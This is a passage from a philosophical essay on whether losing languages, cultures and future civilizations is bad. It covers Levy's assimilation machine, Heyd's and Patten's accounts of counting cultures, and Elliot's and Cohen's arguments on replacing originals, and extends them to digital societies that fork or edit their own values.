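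Davis calls the scientific argument strong but limited, because it requires only a careful record of the language, not a community that speaks it. Knowledge about plants or soils is much the same, since people can usually translate it. A record would be less adequate if each language carried its own view of the world, as some advocates of saving languages believe. Davis thinks the experimental evidence for this is thin. In one experiment, the effect was so small that hardly anyone would spend much to preserve it. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers matched shades of blue 124 milliseconds faster when the right and wrong answers fell on opposite sides of that boundary. English speakers showed no such difference.

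The linguist John McWhorter goes further, comparing the differences between languages to the two ways of pronouncing "disgusting", which arose by chance and express no difference in outlook (*McWhorter on the Death of Languages*, First Things, 2009). The Wilson Quarterly's *Don't Cry for Eyak* gives another of his examples, the Latin *augustus*, which became *agosto* in Spain and *août* in France. This is a good argument about sounds, but it applies less to vocabulary, which is more likely to reflect a community's interests.

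The second reason is that speakers may want to keep their language because it is part of who they are. Davis thinks this wish is almost always necessary for a preservation effort to succeed, and arguably enough to justify one. In the 1970s many of the Hualapai of Arizona feared that English was displacing their language, and their school began teaching in both languages. In 1982, staff visited the homes of 157 pupils and found that 92 per cent came from families who mainly spoke Hualapai, but the children mostly spoke English, even at home. The parents had an interest in reversing this, regardless of what linguists thought of the language.

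A third reason is that in many places languages declined because someone suppressed them. McWhorter himself notes in The New Republic's *Dying Languages Should Be Saved* that American schools often forbade Native American children to speak their home languages. Berreby cites the preservationist James Crawford, who observes that language death does not happen in privileged communities. Lehmann's *The value of a language* (2006) criticizes the scholar Abram de Swaan for mocking linguists' sentimentality without mentioning how brutally governments have suppressed minority languages. If people lost their language through injustice, others may owe them help in recovering it.

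The fourth reason is the value of the language itself. Malik notes that the preservationists' argument implies a moral good in keeping languages "even when no one wishes to speak them". Krauss made a similar claim when he called every language a supreme achievement of collective human genius. He asked whether we should mourn Eyak, an Alaskan language, any less than the panda. Eyak had two elderly speakers at the time, and its last native speaker died in 2008.

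Suppose all the speakers of a language willingly adopt another one, nobody has ever pressured them, and linguists have recorded everything they could.

| Reason | What would satisfy it | After a willing shift with a full record |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the language | An accurate record | Mostly satisfied |
| Interests and identity of speakers | Whatever the speakers want | Favours the shift, unless someone later regrets it |
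| Redress for coercion | Help for the people wronged | Does not apply |
| Value of the language itself | Continued use | Remains |

Even a full record of a language may leave something out. Hale pointed out that some verse and song depends so closely on a language's sounds and grammar that it could not exist without that language. Recordings would keep the old songs but not the ones that later speakers would have composed. If those songs would have been good, their absence is a loss, though it is hard to call it a loss to anyone in particular. This reason for valuing the language is still instrumental, because it values the language as a source of songs.

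### Damin and Dahalo

Hale ended the 1992 collection with an example of what can disappear along with a language. The Lardil people of Mornington Island, off the coast of Queensland, had a second vocabulary called Damin, which men learned at an advanced stage of initiation. A man speaking Damin kept Lardil grammar but replaced every word. Damin had fewer than 200 words, few enough to learn in a day, yet its users could express almost any idea in it.

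They managed this because each word covered a family of concepts. Damin replaced Lardil's nineteen pronouns with two words, one for any group that included the speaker and one for any group that did not. One verb stood for most actions, from eating to stealing, and another for harmful ones such as biting and chopping. Damin also had click consonants, otherwise found only in Africa, and a few sounds that Hale knew from no other language. He thought it might well reveal the structure of a complete vocabulary better than any other system of analysis.

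Missionaries forbade initiation early in the twentieth century, so by 1960 only a few older men could use Damin. The last fluent user died some years before Hale wrote. Hale considered its loss a disaster comparable to the destruction of any human treasure and noted that most of the people responsible never knew it existed.

Damin is an awkward case for McWhorter because its vocabulary looks deliberately invented rather than produced by drifting pronunciation. But it is also weak support for a general claim about languages. Few languages come with anything like it, and someone could admire Damin as an intellectual work while feeling indifferent to the loss of an ordinary language. The missionaries' ban also makes Damin a case for redress, so Hale's readers cannot easily tell how much of their regret would remain if the Lardil had simply lost interest.

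The phonetician Peter Ladefoged replied the same year in *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged, 1992). He praised his colleagues' work but denied that all responsible linguists shared their aims. Tanzania was trying to build a united nation, and its people saw the spread of Swahili as a major part of that effort and tribalism as a threat to it. Ladefoged thought a linguist who appeared to help preserve tribalism there would be acting irresponsibly.

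Ladefoged also described a conversation with a speaker of Dahalo, a dying language of Kenya. He asked the man whether his teenage sons spoke it. The man said they could follow it but spoke only Swahili. He smiled as he said so, and seemed proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asked who he was to say the man was wrong. In *Language Endangerment*, Mufwene credits Ladefoged with asking what speakers themselves gain and lose by changing languages, a question most writers on the subject had neglected.

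Nancy Dorian, a linguist who studied the decline of Scottish Gaelic, answered Ladefoged in 1993. She argued that people tend to give up a language when others look down on them for speaking it, so we can learn little from their decision about what they would choose on equal terms. She added that descendants often regret a choice their parents or grandparents were glad to make. The Dahalo speaker's grandchildren might wish he had taught his sons.

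Dorian's reply weakens Ladefoged's example without refuting his general point. The man's pride in his sons' schooling does not show that he wanted them to lose Dahalo, since children can learn two languages, and he might have been even prouder of sons who spoke both. But if he and his descendants preferred Swahili alone, Dorian's objection would not apply. She and Ladefoged disagree mainly about what is good for speakers and their families, and their exchange does not settle whether losing a language matters if nobody ever regrets it.

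### Levy's assimilation machine

Levy's thought experiment removes the pressure and the regret. As Baum and Owe describe it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The members of a minority culture, such as the Inuit or Aboriginal Australians, are at a disadvantage in a society with a different majority culture.
2. A machine can turn any of them, painlessly, into a typical member of the majority, such as a Western liberal who speaks English.
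3. All of them choose to use the machine.
4. They gain the advantages of belonging to the majority and may be better off than before.
5. The minority culture no longer exists.
6. Even so, it seems that something bad has happened.

If the members have gained, their welfare cannot explain step 6. As Levy saw, the value of variety cannot fully explain it either, because Sober's objection applies to cultures too. The machine therefore seems to support the idea that a culture has value of its own.

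A milder version of the dilemma occurs in ordinary life. The textbook supplement *Identity and Essence* (Broadview Press, 2011) claims that the appeal of mainstream life now erodes aboriginal cultures more than government policy does. Dorian would probably ask how far that appeal results from earlier policy. Step 3 raises a similar question about whether the minority are at a disadvantage because the majority treat them badly. If so, the majority ought to treat them better, and offering them a machine instead adds an insult. Part of the reaction in step 6 may be to that insult. A cleaner test would involve two cultures with equal wealth and standing, where the members of one simply come to prefer the other's way of life.

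Defenders of a person-affecting view can reply in two ways. The blunter reply is that nothing bad has happened. We also feel a pang when a familiar street changes, but we don't conclude that the old street had a value its residents failed to notice.

They can also look for a victim the story leaves out. The neighbours may have enjoyed the minority's music and food. The dead, if they have interests, may have had an interest in the survival of what they worked to pass on. The members themselves may also be victims. Someone who comes out of the machine with different memories, loyalties and beliefs may not be the same person, in which case the machine replaces people rather than helping them. Their satisfaction afterwards would be little evidence that they were not harmed, since the machine gave them the standards they judge the result by.

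We can change the story again to remove each of these victims. In this version, outsiders don't know the culture exists, its ancestors wanted only that their descendants live as they liked, and the change takes place over two generations, with each person changing no more than immigrants often do. Many readers will now find step 6 much less convincing. Those who still think something bad has happened are relying on impersonal value, and the person-affecting thinker can fairly answer that their only evidence is their feeling.

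We have some reason to distrust the feeling, because, as Lehmann notes, people value a thing more when they lose it than when they gain it. We can test it by imagining a second machine, which turns willing members of the majority into members of a wholly new culture and leaves them exactly as well off as before. If variety among cultures were all that mattered, failing to use the second machine would be about as bad as using the first, but hardly anyone would think so. Our dislike of losing things may distort our judgement, or we may value an inheritance, which an old culture has and a new one lacks.

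### What could make a culture valuable in itself?

The best-known liberal defence of minority cultures, by the philosopher Will Kymlicka, gives no grounds for condemning the machine. Kymlicka argues that a culture matters because it gives its members meaningful options for how to live. On this account a culture has instrumental value, and one good reason to protect it is that moving to another is hard, a difficulty the machine removes entirely.

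Courtois (2008), in *A Liberal Defence of the Intrinsic Value of Cultures*, considers Kymlicka's account inadequate. He worries that if a culture is only a means, a government short of money could move the culture's members into the majority culture instead of protecting their own. He therefore calls cultures intrinsically valuable, but only insofar as they contribute to their members' wellbeing and autonomy. This makes sense if belonging to a culture is part of a good life, as friendship is, rather than a means to one. But the value disappears when the members lose their attachment. Courtois says they must be free to abandon their culture, and that forcing them to keep it for its intrinsic value would be self-defeating. His account gives no reason to regret a willing and well-informed use of the machine.

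He draws on the legal philosopher Denise Réaume, who defended official language rights in 2000 by appealing to the intrinsic value of languages. Réaume distinguishes between enforcing assimilation and facilitating it, which Kymlicka had treated together. A government that closes minority schools enforces assimilation, while one that offers free classes in the majority language facilitates it. The assimilation machine makes assimilation as easy as possible and forces nobody. Réaume's distinction suggests a complaint that does not depend on force. If a language is valuable to its speakers for its own sake, a government that spends heavily on helping them leave it and nothing on helping them keep it is hardly neutral. The complaint still concerns how the government treats the speakers, so it would no longer apply if keeping the language were as easy as leaving it.

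Jeremy Waldron, a political philosopher, doubts that people need a culture of their own. He thinks they can live well on ideas, stories and customs from many places. According to Courtois, Jürgen Habermas endorses Waldron's view and warns against treating particular cultures as endangered species. Habermas thinks that cultural rights should give people access to a variety of traditions, not just the one they were born into. This is a strong objection to preserving every culture intact, but it depends on there being many traditions to draw on, and if everyone used the machine there would eventually be only one. Waldron's view may therefore give people an interest in keeping several cultures going, though not in keeping any particular one.

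Lehmann tries to show that every language has intrinsic value. In outline, he argues:

1. Communicating with each other and understanding the world are essential to being human.
2. Nothing serves these two goals as well as language does.
3. Human language exists only in the form of particular languages.
4. So each particular language inherits the value of human language.

The first three premises are plausible, but they show only that people need some language. Everyone needs shelter, and shelter exists only as particular buildings, but it doesn't follow that we should keep every building. Lehmann himself observes that a whole community can switch from one language to another. His argument also fits badly with his definition of value, on which an object has value for some evaluator and some purpose. If nobody had any purpose for a language, it is unclear what value it could have on that definition.

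He is more persuasive when he argues that "other peoples' values are values". Each of us depends on others to respect what we care about, so we should respect what they care about, even if it means nothing to us. Dascal, in *Endangered Languages*, similarly urges us to stop ranking other peoples below ourselves and to see them as valuable "both for us and in themselves". These are good reasons not to destroy a culture whose members want it, but they aren't reasons to keep it once the members want something else.

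Some writers defend variety simply because it is attractive. Baum and Owe quote the legal scholar Sienho Yee, who calls social diversity beautiful, glorious and special in itself and adds that "we just like it". The philosopher George Sher dismisses such claims as matters of taste. Baum and Owe reply that one could dismiss any claim about intrinsic value in the same way. That is true, but it leaves us little to say to people who don't share Yee's taste.

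McWhorter's scepticism suggests a way to find out what that taste is for. He asks whether it would be so terrible if everyone spoke one language, and he also imagines a world with one culture and many languages. If that imagined world seems hardly better than one with a single culture and a single language, we mainly value the variety of cultures, and languages matter because they usually accompany it. If it does seem better, we value the languages too.

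That leaves the idea that a culture is an inherited achievement, built by many generations and good for its own sake, as Rolston claims about the lineage of a species. Of the accounts considered here, this one best explains the reaction to Levy's machine. It applies even if every member leaves willingly, it does not depend on how many other cultures there are, and it explains why failing to create a new culture seems less bad than losing an old one. Davis cites a writer, Levi, who similarly infers from how few people care about saving invented languages that we value languages "only so long as they are the product of a certain kind of history".

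Davis finds the comparison with cultural treasures appealing but raises a difficulty. Chaucer's English was also a treasure, and it was as different from any current language as many endangered languages are. He asks whether we should weep for its passing. A defender of inherited achievements can answer that Chaucer's English did not end as Eyak did, because its speakers' descendants gradually turned it into today's English. A species can likewise change into another without its lineage ending. Hale made a related point when he wrote that a living tradition implies change.

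But if gradual change is harmless, a culture could become exactly like its neighbour over five hundred years, with each generation borrowing a little more, and nothing would count as lost at any point. The result would still be the same as if its members had used the machine. The defender must either accept this or say that the achievement consists of more than an unbroken line, perhaps including certain works, practices and ways of thinking that ought to last. In that case, the disappearance of Chaucer's English would be a loss after all, even though we have learned to live with it.

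### A civilization that adopts its neighbour's values

Levy's examples are human minorities, so applying his machine to future civilizations extends his case. Imagine two civilizations that have exchanged messages for several centuries. The members of the smaller one are software, and they value solitude, slow craftsmanship and the memory of their founders. Their neighbours value exploration and play. The members of the smaller civilization come to admire their neighbours' way of life and unanimously decide to adopt it. They can revise their own values directly, so they do not need Levy's imaginary machine. They archive all of their former culture and make the change.

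The archive preserves the knowledge they had, but not what they would have discovered or created if they had stayed as they were. That loss might matter a good deal to others, because discoveries and creations are useful or good. However, the neighbours' way of life might produce just as many.

If all the members of a digital society want to change its values, the change is in their interests, or at least not against them. Dorian raised the difficulty that later generations may miss a language their grandparents gave up. A digital society, however, could give each new member the new values from the start. Nobody would then regret the change, but that would not show that nobody had lost anything.

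Whether redress is due depends on how the members came to admire their neighbours. If the larger civilization controlled the members' energy supply, or had built the systems that advised them on the decision, their unanimous vote would deserve the suspicion Dorian felt when people abandoned a language in the face of contempt. Direct control over values makes this worse, because anyone who could tamper with the members' values could also produce their consent. If the neighbours only lived well where others could see them, the members have no complaint against anyone.

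The value of the culture itself is lost, at least for those who think that inherited achievements are good for their own sake. That value gives members a reason to hesitate before giving up their culture, and perhaps to keep a small community going in the old ways if some of them are willing to stay in it, but it hardly gives outsiders a reason to stop them. Even Courtois, who believes that cultures have intrinsic value, would not make people live by values they no longer hold. Minds made of software have as strong a claim to that freedom as anyone, if they have moral standing at all.

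How much disappears when a civilization's values change also depends on how far those values shaped the rest of its culture. Its people might keep their language, music and laws but use them for different ends. There would then be as many kinds of civilization as before if we classify them by language, but one fewer if we classify them by what they live for.

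## What would count as a distinct kind of civilization?

Anyone who wants many kinds of civilization has to decide which differences make two civilizations distinct in kind. People who count species or languages can usually rely on a classification made by biologists or linguists, but nobody has made one for civilizations.

Heyd argues that no one can classify cultures into distinct kinds without first judging what is valuable. This is one of his main reasons for distrusting the comparison between species and cultures, and it would apply to civilizations too.

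### Diversity of what?

Suppose one supermarket sells more kinds of soup, while another sells fewer kinds but more brands of each. Heyd thinks there is no absolute answer to which offers more variety. A shopper who wants new flavours and a shopper who compares brands will disagree, though neither has made a counting mistake. Similarly, we cannot say which of two rooms contains more objects until we know what counts as one object, since a full bookcase could count as one or two hundred.

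Heyd therefore distinguishes diversity from mere plurality, which is just the number of different items in a group. Diversity is plurality that somebody finds valuable or interesting. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To say how diverse a group is, we must first sort its members into kinds.
2. We can sort any group in many ways.
3. We choose among these ways by deciding which differences matter.
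4. So every judgement about diversity already contains a judgement of value.
5. So it is circular to praise a habitat or a society for its diversity, as if its diversity were a neutral fact about it.

The argument is strong against anyone who presents diversity as a scientific finding that by itself proves diversity is valuable, but weaker against someone who says which differences they care about. A person might hold that differences in art, government and ways of raising the young matter, and that a future with more of them is better. That claim isn't circular, because someone else could accept the same list and still deny that having more of these differences is an improvement.

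What counts as a distinct kind of civilization also depends on why people want variety. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz holds that people need a range of worthwhile and clearly different options to choose their own lives, but Heyd replies that a single culture can contain all those options. He is more impressed by the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, who argues that no culture expresses every human value, so people need other cultures around them to see the limits of their own, even if they would never join one. If we extend these arguments to civilizations, Raz's supports variety within each society and Parekh's supports having different neighbouring societies that know about each other, but neither gives a reason to want variety among societies that never meet.

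Heyd admits that biodiversity depends on categories too. A conservationist can try to increase the variety within a habitat or the differences between habitats, and these aims may conflict. But he thinks the problem is worse for cultures, because the classification of species seems to have some basis in nature, while people are always rebuilding their cultures and borrowing from others.

This contrast is real but only one of degree, because biologists also dispute where one species ends and another begins. A common test is whether two populations interbreed, but it doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex, and it gives awkward results for wolves and coyotes, which can have fertile young together. Still, two societies can decide to merge, unlike two species of frog.

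### No best amount

Heyd also denies that there is a best level of diversity, just as he denies that there is a best population size. He thinks several levels are optimal, each for some purpose, and that no common scale exists for comparing them. Variety within a species may help that species adapt, while variety among species may keep a habitat stable. When Europeans settled the Americas, they changed the mix of cultures there, much as a foreign species changes an isolated habitat. Some people think this was an improvement, and many think it was a disaster. In Heyd's view, we could not determine who is right by measuring the variety before and after.

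Heyd concludes that we can never judge whether one system is more diverse than another, which seems too strong. We can rank three societies that differ only in their flags below three that differ in their flags, languages, governments and aims. We don't first have to decide which differences matter, because any way of sorting that separates the first three will also separate the other three. Heyd's point applies when each group is more varied than the other in some respect, which is probably the case in most real choices.

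Someone who prefers a varied future to a uniform one doesn't need to know how much variety is best, only that some is better than none. Heyd could reply that variety is good only for a purpose, and that it serves no purpose if lives go equally well in both futures. But this reply assumes that variety is never good for its own sake, which is the point in dispute.

Heyd also objects to the idea that species and cultures are both achievements, which Dworkin takes seriously and which resembles Rolston's view of lineages. Heyd says that an achievement results from intentional effort, and that we respect it because we respect whoever achieved it. Evolution is not intentional, so species are not achievements. We may feel awe at a process so much older than ourselves, but that awe does not apply to things people have made. He concludes that the best reason for preserving either species or cultures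 does not apply to the other.

By Heyd's test, a society of AIs that its founders carefully designed would count as an achievement more clearly than most languages do, since most languages developed without a plan, as French did from Latin. Those who value old languages above new designs could reply that an achievement needs no overall plan, because the speakers who gradually turned Latin into French each meant something by what they said, even though none of them was trying to create a new language.

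### Counting cultures by their history

If cultures have no fixed boundaries, we need another way to tell them apart. Patten, a political theorist who wants to defend the rights of minority cultures, proposes one in *Rethinking Culture* (2011). He has to answer critics who think the idea of a distinct culture is confused. They argue that if a culture is a set of beliefs held by all its members and nobody else, hardly any cultures exist, because members disagree with each other and often agree with outsiders. But if a culture does not require shared beliefs, they say, it is unclear how to count cultures, or how to tell a culture that has changed from one that has disappeared.

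According to Patten, people have a distinct culture to the extent that one set of conditions has shaped all of them and different conditions have shaped everyone else. These conditions include families, schools, workplaces, news media and language. People shaped by the same conditions can still disagree, just as children of the same parents can grow up to disagree about almost everything.

A culture continues, on this account, as long as its existing members control the upbringing of new ones. Patten illustrates this with two cases:

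- In the 1950s and 1960s the French speakers of Quebec transformed their values and institutions. But the people who did so had grown up among French-speaking Quebecers and went on to raise the next generation, so the culture continued.
- Misael, a skilled archer of the Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon, moved his family to a river town with a better school. His children will learn in Spanish from teachers who are not Machiguenga, and will later work for employers who are not Machiguenga either. If enough families make the same choice, the culture will disappear, even though its own members chose the move.

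Patten notes that many biologists similarly define a species as a line of descent that does not interbreed with others, rather than by its traits, because members of a species vary so much. Lines of descent can also branch. The French and French-Canadian cultures of 1800 both continued the French culture of 1600, but they differed from each other. So a culture can continue an earlier one without being identical to it.

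Patten gives three replies to the objection that his account produces too many cultures, since every county and family shapes its members a little differently. First, families often pass on what the wider society has taught them, so millions of households may all be applying the same process. Second, when the same institutions treat men and women differently, they produce one culture with two roles, not two cultures. Third, the difference in formation must be large enough to matter, given our reasons for caring about cultures. He accepts that what counts as a culture therefore depends partly on the questions we want to answer.

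This last concession brings Patten close to Heyd, because our values decide how much difference in formation is enough to make two cultures distinct. Once we have set that threshold, the count depends only on who brought up whom. Patten's account lets us count cultures without listing traits that every member must have, but it still requires a value judgement.

### Societies that can copy, merge and edit themselves

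Patten writes about human beings, but we can extend his account to digital societies. Members of such a society might have some values installed by their makers before they begin to live, and acquire the rest through training or experience instead of school. Both processes shape beliefs and values, so they would count as formation in Patten's sense, and whoever controls them would control whether the culture continues.

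Suppose a digital society copies itself and sends the copy to another star, where it loses contact with home. Both societies continue the original, as France and French Canada did, but each raises its own new members, so they gradually become separate cultures. Seddon (2011), in *The Ethical Patiency of Cultural Heritage*, imagines a similar case in which England sinks into the sea and its survivors scatter around the world in small groups. He thinks we could hardly deny that these groups are English as long as they still live in recognizably English ways, even if those ways differ from group to group. If all of them drift far enough, we would probably say that English culture is no longer a living culture.

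The copies might never drift, however. Digital societies could protect their values against change and still be exactly alike after a thousand years without contact. If we counted only separate lines of upbringing, each copy would be a distinct kind of civilization, even in a cosmos full of identical copies. Hardly anyone who wants a varied future would accept that. Patten's requirement that the difference in formation should matter avoids this result, since exact copies form their members in the same way. But applying it means judging what the societies are like as well as where they came from.

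Merging causes a different problem, because it may reduce the number of kinds of civilization without ending any culture. Lineages that have long been separate seldom rejoin, but cultures often do. Seddon compares cultures to waterways, which may have several sources and several outlets. John Stuart Mill, whom Heyd quotes, welcomed the blending of nationalities, which he thought would soften their extremes and combine their strengths. If two digital societies merge and bring up their new members together, there is one fewer society. But outsiders have not taken control of either society's young, so on Patten's account we could say that both cultures continue in the combined society.

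On Patten's account, whether the culture of the civilization that votes to adopt its neighbour's values continues depends on who shapes its new members. If its members edit their own values and go on shaping each new generation themselves, they resemble the Quebecers, and their culture has changed but continues. If they let the neighbour shape new members, they resemble Misael's family, and their culture is ending, even though the values might be the same as in the first case. Someone who cares about what civilizations live for will think that this account misses the main loss, because there is one fewer way of life in either case.

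If one developer trained the minds that founded a hundred digital societies, and goes on training all their new members, then the same process shapes all of them, and they could be much closer to one culture than to a hundred. This could be true even though the societies might have different flags, laws and names, and their members might feel fiercely distinct. Patten warns that people can have a strong group identity without a separate culture, citing the philosopher Anthony Appiah, who thinks many Americans identify strongly with groups that barely exist any longer as separate cultures.

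Seddon avoids strict counting by marking every story, custom and artwork as a point and drawing a line wherever one has influenced another. Cultures then appear as dense clusters with blurred edges, as mountains appear on a map where the contour lines crowd together. This looser picture suits societies that copy and merge, because a cluster doesn't need a single source or a sharp border. But Seddon recognizes that judging which connections are important may already presuppose a view of what is valuable, so his picture also faces Heyd's problem.

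### Ten forks or three separate societies?

Suppose a digital society ran for 190 years and then split into ten forks, which, as in software, are copies that develop separately. Each fork changed a few settings, such as how much risk its members accept and how long they deliberate before a vote, and the forks have now been apart for ten years. Suppose also that three other societies have separate origins, one founded by human settlers and two by AIs from different developers. Are the ten forks more diverse than the three societies?

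The forks count as ten kinds of civilization if any difference between societies is enough to make a new kind, but as only one if we count by origin. The alternative has three kinds on either count.

We can compare differences in values using Rao-Stirling diversity, the average difference between two societies drawn at random with replacement. Suppose any two of the ten forks differ by 0.1 and any two of the three separate societies differ by 0.6. Two draws from the forks pick different ones nine times in ten, so the forks score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Two draws from the separate societies pick different ones two times in three, so they score 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.40. But a small change of settings could have a large effect on values. If one setting controls how much members care about strangers, the forks might differ by 0.6, while the separate societies might have come to agree with each other and differ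 by only 0.2. The forks would then score 0.54 and the separate societies 0.13.

We can measure the difference in descent between two societies as the fraction of their history they have spent apart. The forks have spent 10 of their 200 years apart, so they differ by 0.05, while the separate societies have no shared history and differ by 1.

| Measure | Ten forks | Three separate societies | More diverse |
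|---|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds, counting every difference | 10 | 3 | Forks |
| Number of kinds, counting origins | 1 | 3 | Separate societies |
| Values, if the settings have small effects | 0.09 | 0.40 | Separate societies |
| Values, if the settings have large effects and the separate societies have come to agree | 0.54 | 0.13 | Forks |
| Descent | 0.05 | 0.67 | Separate societies |

All these numbers are invented, and the ranking by descent would change with time. After about 543 years apart, the forks would rank above the separate societies even if none of the ten had changed its way of life, which is another reason not to rely on descent alone.

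Another method, which Baum and Owe attribute to the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, is to count the distinct attributes found in a group. Suppose each society has 100 attributes. If ten forks share 97 and each has three of its own, the group has 127 attributes. If three separate societies share 20 and each has 80 of its own, that group has 260. Each new fork would add only three attributes, so it would take 55 forks to exceed the separate societies' total. A digital society might easily make that many, and rewarding diversity on this measure would give societies a reason to fork.

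Baum and Owe run into the same difficulty with languages. They imagine a box that makes whatever is inside it as diverse as possible, and ask what it should do with the human population if everyone already shares one language. It could give each person a second language unrelated to any other, or create a rich family of related languages. Each result would be the most diverse under some definition. They tentatively suggest that a large collection should include both close and distant relatives, because a collection of equally unrelated things has a monotonous pattern. On that view, a future with some forks and some separate societies might be better than one where no two societies have anything in common.

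Baum and Owe also distinguish differences of type from differences of amount. Most people who value biodiversity want different sorts of living things, not habitats with different numbers of animals. Forks that accept a little more or less risk differ only in amount, which may be why they hardly seem to be different kinds. But Baum and Owe admit that the line is blurry, since carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide are different substances even though only the number of oxygen atoms changes. A large enough change in a single quantity could also make a new kind of society.

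Differences in values, art and ways of living seem the best starting point here, because they explain why exact copies add nothing. Descent is still useful evidence of such differences, since societies with separate origins are more likely to differ in ways nobody has thought to measure. Forks share every assumption their makers did not think to change.

### What it costs to lose one kind

The way we count kinds also affects how bad it is to lose one. Sober's objection that one loss among millions hardly matters is weaker when there are few kinds. We can calculate how much weaker with a simple formula.

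Suppose the value of variety grows as the natural logarithm of the number of kinds. Each new kind then adds value, but less than the one before. If one of *n* kinds disappears, the loss is ln(*n*) − ln(*n* − 1), or about 1/*n* when *n* is large.

| Number of kinds | Example | Cost of losing one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A few early civilizations | 0.223 |
| 7,000 | Roughly the number of living languages | 0.00014 |
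| 8 million | A common estimate of the number of species | 0.000000125 |

By this formula, losing one of five civilizations reduces variety about 1,600 times as much as losing one of 7,000 languages, and almost 1.8 million times as much as losing one of 8 million species. Sober's objection is therefore much weaker when there are only a few civilizations, but if there were ten thousand, losing one would reduce variety by only 0.0001.

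The formula is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that the value of variety follows a logarithm, and the formula treats all kinds as equally common and equally different. If every kind added the same amount of value, losing one of 8 million would remove as much value as losing one of five. The formula also can't measure the loss of the last kind, because zero has no logarithm. And it measures losses in units of variety, so it can't be used to compare the loss of a civilization with harm to the people in it.

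We also have to decide what to count before we can use the formula. If a future contains all thirteen societies from the example above and each is its own kind, losing any one lowers the result by 0.08. If we count by origin, there are only four kinds. Losing one of the three separate societies then lowers the result by 0.29, and losing a fork doesn't change it as long as another fork survives.

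## Can a revived, copied or newly designed civilization replace an original?

The logarithmic formula treats the loss of any kind as permanent. But people can replant a dune after mining it, and a digital society might store a complete copy of itself. If we could remake whatever we destroyed, a loss would last only until somebody repaired it. Two philosophers have denied that an equally good replacement always makes up for an original. One cites how the original came about, and the other cites the mere fact that the original exists.

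### Elliot on restored nature

Around 1980, Australians were arguing about whether companies should mine the sands of Fraser Island. The deputy prime minister, Doug Anthony, suggested that mining could resume once the community knew more about how the companies reclaimed the land. Elliot, in *Faking Nature*, a paper from 1982, called the idea behind such promises the restoration thesis. It holds that creating something of equal value later compensates for destroying something valuable now. Elliot granted, for the sake of argument, that the repair might be so good that no inspection could reveal the mine. He still thought that something would be missing:

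1. People reasonably value some things partly for how they came about.
2. A wild landscape is one of these things, because part of its value lies in having developed without human interference.
3. A restored landscape, however exact, came about differently.
4. So a restored landscape lacks part of the value of the original.

Elliot supported premise 1 with three examples. In the first, a council engineer wants to lay sewer pipes where a fragile sculpture stands, and promises the owner a replica that no expert could tell from the original. In the second, someone hoping for a Vermeer on their birthday receives a perfect copy of one that no longer exists. Elliot thinks neither person has been fully compensated. In the third, the owner of a delicate carving stops admiring it after learning that its maker killed someone to get the bone. Here the object's origin reduces its value, which would matter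 for a civilization whose founders had wiped out another to get its resources.

Elliot rejects the objection that two things exactly alike must be equally valuable, because it assumes that only present features count, which is the point in dispute. He also argues that a loss need not be noticeable. He imagines three situations for John, who loves wilderness. First a machine gives John the experience of hiking, then he walks among plastic trees, and finally he walks through a real forest that people replanted after strip mining. John is happy each time because he doesn't know the truth. Elliot considers each situation better than the last, and the replanted forest far better than the plastic one, but even there John gets less than he wanted.

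Elliot allows that a good restoration recovers most of what was valuable. He also says that the value it does not recover is only one among many and that other considerations may outweigh it.

Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, rejects the comparison with forged art. He separates malicious restorations, which people use to excuse doing damage, from benevolent ones, which try to repair past damage. This distinction is a good reason to judge a mining company and volunteer tree planters differently. It does less to answer Elliot's argument about value, because the new forest lacks the old one's history no matter who planted it.

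A harder problem is that everything has a unique history, as Matthes (2013) points out in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*. Someone who loses an umbrella is usually happy with a new one, even though no other umbrella has been through the same storms. If a unique history made a thing irreplaceable, everything would be irreplaceable. We therefore have to say which histories matter, and why. Elliot's answer for landscapes is that we value a wild river partly because it exists independently of us. That answer doesn't apply to civilizations, because every civilization is made by someone.

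Only premise 1 can carry over, and it needs a new second premise about why a society's origins matter. Elliot's comparison of a castle beside a Scottish loch with an exact replica in a future theme park suggests what that premise could be. The castle is as artificial as the replica, but people built it for defence and lived in it for centuries. He values wilderness for its "causal continuity with the past", and a castle or a civilization can have that too.

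It is less clear what breaks this continuity. Elliot says that a forest devastated by people lacks the right connection to the original even if it regrows by itself. Yet mountain ash forests regrow from seed after severe fires, and few people would think less of them for that. If they are right, a gap between the old forest and the new one is harmless in itself, and Elliot is troubled because people caused it. Whether such a gap matters becomes important once a society can stop and start again.

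### Cohen on keeping what exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could take their place. He gave three grounds for it. The first is personal attachment. Matthes quotes him on an eraser he had carried throughout his academic career and would not have swapped for one of the same shape and dingy colour. The second is that a thing can deserve to survive as the particular valuable thing it is, whether or not anyone has a personal tie to it. The third is that we should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit ourselves. Cohen concentrated on the second, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

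1. Some existing things are valuable for their own sake.
2. Anyone who would replace such a thing as soon as something slightly better came along is treating it as a mere container for value.
3. It is a mistake to treat it that way.
4. So we have a reason to keep it, even when a slightly better thing could replace it.

The bias has limits, which Bader (2013) expresses as an inequality in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book in which Cohen's essay later appeared. We should replace an existing thing only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where *x* is its value, *y* is the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* has because the thing exists. If a traditional festival is worth 100 and has an extra weight of 10, a new festival worth 105 would not justify ending it, but one worth 115 would.

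Bader then objects that the new festival, once it exists, has extra weight of its own. If that is also 10, the town has given up 110 and gained 115, so the change that looked wrong beforehand looks right afterwards. Cohen could refuse to count a bonus that exists only because the town chose to create it. Bader replies that this works only while the town is deciding. Afterwards, its people would have no reason to leave the bonus out, so they should dread the change and then be glad of it. He thinks Cohen would do better to say that existing things have a status we must respect, which we cannot capture by adding points to their score. That seems right, and it would preserve most of Cohen's conclusion.

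In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass offers a simpler reply for those who want to maximize value. The old thing may seem less valuable only because we forgot to count its history. If a historic building's past adds enough to its value, keeping it already produces the most value, and we need no special bias to justify keeping it. Sass thinks this explains many of Cohen's cases. But he finds it intuitive that our reasons to preserve historically significant things can be stronger than their value would suggest, and he explains this by the respect we owe to a heritage.

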